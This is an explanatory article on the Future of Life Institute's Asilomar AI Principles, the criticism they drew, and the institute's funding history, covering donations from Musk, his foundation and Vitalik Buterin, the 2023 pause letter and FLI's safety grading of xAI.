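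The difficulty is the word "designed". A company's engineers might use one AI system to write much of the code for its successor, and that system to write much of the code for the next. The company could truthfully say it had not designed any of them to improve itself, although the effect would be similar. The signatories also did not specify how fast "rapidly" is, which measures count as strict, or whether the company may judge its own compliance.

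Principle 23, the broadest, would require anyone developing superintelligence to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and benefit people everywhere, not a single country or company. A company that took this seriously could not build superintelligence mainly to enrich its shareholders or give its own government an advantage. But any company could easily claim that its product would benefit everyone, and nobody has the job of deciding whether that is true. Lin called this perhaps the most ambitious principle and expected every group to insist that its own ethics were the best.

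Principle 23 also implies that building superintelligence could be acceptable. By September 2025, FLI was calling for a ban on developing it until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that doing so would be safe.

### Signatures and influence

More than 800 people had signed the principles by the end of January 2017, and the total has since reached 5,720. The signatories include Musk, Hawking, Hassabis, Bengio and LeCun. The principles did not bind those who signed, including Musk, who later started his own AI company.

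California's legislature endorsed the principles on 30 August 2018. Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) describes the measure, ACR 215, as legislation that passed unanimously, but it was a resolution that expressed support without requiring anyone to act. FLI acknowledged in the same announcement that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Kevin Kiley, the assemblyman behind the resolution, said it would help reinforce "California's competitive edge" in AI, an argument that fits poorly with the document's principle against racing.

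In 2023 another assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) to express support for the principles again. The bill-tracking service LegiScan shows that it went to a committee that August and did not advance further. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024, but the legislature's two-year session ended that day, so the date may only mark the end of the session.

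There is little evidence that the Asilomar principles influenced later documents, although FLI calls them among the most influential of their kind. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019. They share several themes with FLI's list, such as safety, transparency and respect for human values, but the OECD could have taken these from earlier work. Stanford, the White House and the engineering association IEEE had all published proposals before Asilomar, and Lin signed FLI's list because he saw it as a "meta-analysis" of such work.

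### Objections

Most critics found the principles too vague. Alexander called most of them "generic platitudes", and Mind Matters' *Asilomar AI Principles* (2021) dismissed them as "a few vague ethical aspirations" that would guide "a top-down control regime". The objection about control is hard to reconcile with the one about vagueness, since principles this loose give nobody much control.

Lin made a more precise criticism of Principle 21, which calls for efforts against catastrophic risks "commensurate with their expected impact". This could mean multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Lin imagined a disaster with a 0.000001 percent chance of affecting everyone in the world. If it killed 8 billion people, the expected toll would be 80 deaths, a manageable number. But if the calculation also includes all the people who would never be born, the harm can be so large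 that even a tiny probability outweighs every ordinary problem. The signatories did not settle which calculation they meant.

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, objected to the emphasis on distant dangers, although he too had signed. As a scientist, he agreed with Principle 19, a warning against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, but he thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He considered that a distraction from job losses and from terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville defended the principle by comparing it to cryptography, where researchers routinely plan for the worst case. He argued that no harm would be done if AI turned out to be less capable than they had assumed. His argument does not fully address Weld's concern that other problems would lose attention in the meantime.

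FLI printed Weld's objection on its website, next to comments from supporters. In their *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers had offered the principles as "aspirational goals" rather than rules and hoped for "vigorous discussion". That is a reasonable answer to the charge of vagueness, but it concedes the point about enforcement. Lin thought norms were "much better than nothing" but warned against making them the main defence.

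The participants had also come by invitation, mostly from the United States and Europe. Alexander wrote that some were well connected with their own governments but realised they lacked similar contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia. This gap was serious because the group's principles on racing and the common good depend on rival countries cooperating. FLI later posted Chinese and Russian translations and opened the principles to public signature, which let researchers in those countries endorse the text after the vote on its wording.

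## Later Musk Foundation giving and FLI's funding today

In 2021 the Musk Foundation, Musk's private charity, gave FLI another $4 million. This is the only gift from Musk or his foundation since Asilomar that public records clearly show. In the same year, another donor gave FLI cryptocurrency worth more than 160 times as much, and that donation has been its main source of funding since. FLI now refuses donations from Musk's AI company.

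### The 2021 grant

Sophie Alexander found the $4 million in the foundation's tax filing (*Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year*, 2022). Intellispect, a website that republishes such filings, lists the money's stated purpose as supporting "research and initiatives for safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future". This is almost identical to the opening of FLI's early mission statement, which suggests that the money was for FLI's work in general.

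The Musk Foundation's $4 million was more than FLI had received from all its donors together in any year up to 2020. Open Philanthropy had given FLI $626,000 over the previous four years. The $4 million was 2.5 percent of the roughly $160 million the Musk Foundation gave away in 2021, which included $55 million to St Jude Children's Research Hospital and $54 million to the X Prize Foundation for a carbon-removal contest.

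Several grant recipients told Bloomberg that their main contact at the foundation was Igor Kurganov, a professional poker player active in effective altruism. This movement tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar, and many of its members consider AI risk a top priority. Kurganov may therefore have been involved in the FLI grant, but Sophie Alexander saw few obvious signs that the movement had affected Musk's giving as a whole.

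### What a donor-advised fund can hide

Musk could also have given FLI money through donor-advised funds without any filing connecting it to him. By 2018 his foundation had given away about $100 million, about $75 million of it through such funds. It put another $35 million into donor-advised funds at Fidelity Charitable in 2024 and $20 million in 2025.

For example, the foundation could pay $20 million into such a fund, and Musk could then recommend that Fidelity send $1 million of it to FLI. The foundation's tax return would list Fidelity as the recipient of the $20 million. Fidelity's return would list the $1 million to FLI among thousands of other grants, without identifying the account it came from. FLI's public return does not name its donors. All three returns would be accurate, but readers could not use them to connect Musk to FLI.

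FLI's income limits how much could have arrived this way. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, which draws on FLI's entry in the European Union's Transparency Register, lists its 2023 income as $624,714, of which one unnamed individual gave $600,000. Even if that individual was Musk, the amount was small by his standards. The limit for 2025 is much lower. FLI also has to report its donors to the German parliament's register of lobbyists, and Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) lists about €38.5 million in gifts for that year. All but at most €40,000 came from the Lightcone Foundation, which has no known connection to Musk.

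The Musk Foundation's 2024 grant list does not include FLI either. A large hidden gift since 2020 would therefore have to have been made in 2021, 2022 or 2024, and there is no evidence of one.

### OpenAI received more

Musk gave more money to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, than he is known to have given to FLI. His foundation gave OpenAI $10 million directly by 2018. *Elon Musk, Anthropic pledge to give away billions of dollars in shares* (Deutscher, 2026) puts his total at $38 million, out of a pledged $1 billion. In his 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk put the total at more than $44 million. By either figure, most of the money did not come from the foundation's direct grants.

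Musk gave FLI at most about $14 million, assuming he paid his whole 2015 pledge, plus an unknown amount for Asilomar. Even while he was FLI's main supporter, he spent considerably more on OpenAI, which would build advanced AI, than on research into how others could build it safely. He may have seen these as the same cause, since OpenAI's founders also promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. But he fell out with the other founders after proposing to take majority control, and OpenAI later became a competitor of his own AI company.

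### The foundation's other giving

The Musk Foundation's website contains only 33 words, according to Internazionale's *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026), an Italian version of an article in The Economist. The site lists AI safety among the causes the foundation supports. But the grant list in the foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for 2024 includes no organisation known for AI safety work. The closest possibility is $1.5 million to MIT for unspecified "research programs". Other grants paid for coding lessons, disaster relief, a hospital system and a hiking trail in Austin.

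Of the $474 million that the Musk Foundation gave away in 2024, $370 million went to The Foundation, a nonprofit that Musk set up to run a school in Bastrop, Texas. The tax return lists the same Austin post office box for both organisations. In 2025, The Foundation received more than $310 million of the nearly $400 million given away, according to Tronco (2026) in *Elon Musk's $16 billion foundation gave away $400 million in 2025*. Tronco also lists $9.4 million for a hospital foundation in Memphis and $5.9 million for an anti-poverty group there, near the data centres of Musk's AI company. Tronco names no AI safety group among the recipients, but the grants listed fall roughly $50 million short of the total.

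Novaknown's *The World's Richest Man Gives Away Less Than You Do* (2026) reports, citing the school's tax return, that the school received Tesla shares worth $407 million in the year to June 2025, sold none of them and spent $767,579. The Musk Foundation can count such a transfer as charitable giving immediately, but the school is a different kind of charity and has no deadline for spending the money.

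One of critics' main complaints is that the Musk Foundation's giving serves Musk's own interests. A New York Times investigation, reprinted by the Deccan Herald, found that about half of the foundation's donations in 2021 and 2022 had some link to Musk, one of his employees or one of his businesses. Fortune (2024) named beneficiaries including a Texas county where debris from a SpaceX rocket had fallen and a small school attended by five of Musk's children.

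Such a link does not always discredit a grant. The $55 million for St Jude helped a SpaceX customer reach his fundraising target, but it also paid to treat very sick children. The FLI grant is also a borderline case, because Musk advised the institute but his companies had no obvious way to profit from the grant.

Critics also say the foundation gives away too little. A US private foundation must pay out about 5 percent of its investment assets each year. In 2022 the Musk Foundation was $234 million short, the fourth-largest shortfall in the country. But Inside Philanthropy's *Elon Musk Sent Most of His Charitable Dollars in 2022* points out that such shortfalls are fairly common and that the law lets a foundation make them up the following year.

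According to its 2024 return, the foundation's assets averaged about $9 billion that year, and after some small adjustments it had to pay out $446 million. It gave away $474 million, but it still owed $422 million from 2023, and the law applies payments to the older debt first. That left only $53 million to count towards 2024, and the foundation had until the end of 2025 to pay the remaining $394 million. The "nearly $400 million" it gave in 2025 is about what it needed to clear that debt, which would leave almost the whole 2025 requirement to be met in 2026. The foundation is about a year behind, which is legal, and it seems to give roughly what the law requires.

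Musk's reply, quoted by Tronco, is that it is "very difficult" to give money away in a way that does real good. He also regards his companies as his main contribution to humanity, and in August 2026 he agreed with another businessman that many charities do more harm than good. The difficulty is a fair reason for giving slowly, but a weaker one for neglecting AI safety, where FLI had already shown that it could find researchers, have experts judge their proposals and distribute $2 million a year of his money. It also didn't stop him from pledging a SpaceX share to every child in America in October 2026, which would cost about $10.5 billion.

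### Buterin's gift

In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency valued at $665.8 million. FLI's revenue the year before had been $482,479. Its total revenue for 2021 was $549.5 million, according to InfluenceWatch, which is less than the gift's stated value, probably because the cryptocurrency had lost value by the time FLI sold it.

FLI turned most of Buterin's gift into an endowment. That July it announced a grant programme funded with his money and worth $25 million, two and a half times Musk's pledge. FLI calls Buterin its "largest donor by far" and says that his gift was unconditional and that he has no role in its decisions.

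The same page shows how FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025:

| Category | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants to other organisations | $26.7 million |
| Contractors and professional fees | $6.5 million |
| Media and outreach | $5.8 million |
| Staff | $5.0 million |
| Events and travel | $1.7 million |
| Office and other expenses | $0.5 million |

FLI began as a volunteer group that passed most of its money on to researchers. Grants are still its largest expense, but its media and outreach budget is now about as large as Musk's share of the 2015 grants.

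The Lightcone Foundation, which provided nearly all of FLI's donations in 2025, appears to have been established with FLI's own money. The grants website Kindora lists a single grant of $162.6 million from FLI to establish it. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but FLI probably made it earlier, since its total spending in 2025 was less than a third of that amount. FLI almost certainly funded the grant with Buterin's money, as no other gift it is known to have received was nearly large enough.

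### Was FLI still "Musk-funded"?

In January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. The report's headline called FLI an "Elon Musk-funded nonprofit". Tegmark replied that FLI had learned of the newspaper's positions during checks some months after making the offer, and had then withdrawn it. In March 2023, coverage of FLI's open letter calling for a pause in AI development again emphasised Musk's money.

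The description would have been fair a few years earlier. FLI received about $13.5 million in contributions from its founding to the end of 2020. If Musk paid the full $10 million through FLI's accounts, he provided nearly three-quarters of that total. By the end of 2021, after Buterin's gift and the Musk Foundation's $4 million, Musk's share of FLI's total contributions had fallen to about 2 percent.

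Calling FLI "Musk-funded" in 2023 was literally true but misleading about who was paying for its work. The label was especially unhelpful in the Swedish case, because there is no evidence that Musk knew about the offer or that it involved his money. It would have been accurate to describe FLI as "once funded mainly by Musk" or "funded mainly by Vitalik Buterin".

Musk was more directly connected to the pause letter because he signed it. In the letter, published in March 2023, FLI asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. Reuters called it a "Musk-backed campaign", which was reasonable because he publicly supported the letter.

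Some critics suspected that FLI's donors stood to gain. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cited, said it promoted a view of AI that "benefits the supporters of FLI". Others argued that the limits FLI wanted on openly available AI models would protect large companies from start-ups. Musk did stand to gain from a pause, since he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month and was years behind OpenAI. But he expected the leading developers to ignore the letter, as they did, and FLI had no financial need to please him.

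### Musk and FLI now

FLI does not take money from large technology companies or from companies trying to build AGI. Its current funding page names two examples, Anthropic and "Elon Musk's SpaceXAI", the business that Musk founded as xAI and that SpaceX acquired in February 2026. What appears to be an earlier version of the page gives the rule without examples. The rule applies to companies, so it does not clearly prevent FLI from accepting another grant from Musk or his foundation. FLI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* adds that donors have no part in its decisions, except Tallinn, who sits on its board.

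Musk was still an adviser to FLI in December 2022, according to Sophie Alexander. It is unclear whether he remains one, but he and FLI have since diverged on whether to develop superintelligence. In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing it. Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who had both signed the pause letter with Musk, signed the statement, but Musk is not among its prominent signatories. Signing would have been awkward for him, since the ban would apply to his own company.

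FLI also grades AI companies on safety. In both 2025 editions of its AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts gave Musk's company xAI a D overall, when the best grade for any company was a C+. The December panel credited xAI with publishing a safety framework but considered it too limited, with too little independent oversight. Musk was FLI's first major donor, so the poor grades are some evidence that his past gifts do not protect him from its criticism.

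Under one of the Asilomar principles, which Musk signed in 2017, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised Musk's company xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without a published account of its safety testing, which the main American developers usually provide. Although the critics worked for competitors and xAI published a short safety document the following month, releasing the model first is the kind of shortcut the principle was meant to discourage.

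When Musk introduced xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but a pause was unrealistic, so he would try to build it well. He argued that an AI whose main goal was to understand the universe would want to keep humanity around, because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. This is a gamble on what such a system would find interesting, and a curious AI might also want to experiment on people. His argument about the pause is stronger, because one company that stops alone does little to slow the others. But every other developer can use the same argument, and each new company that accepts it adds to the competition.
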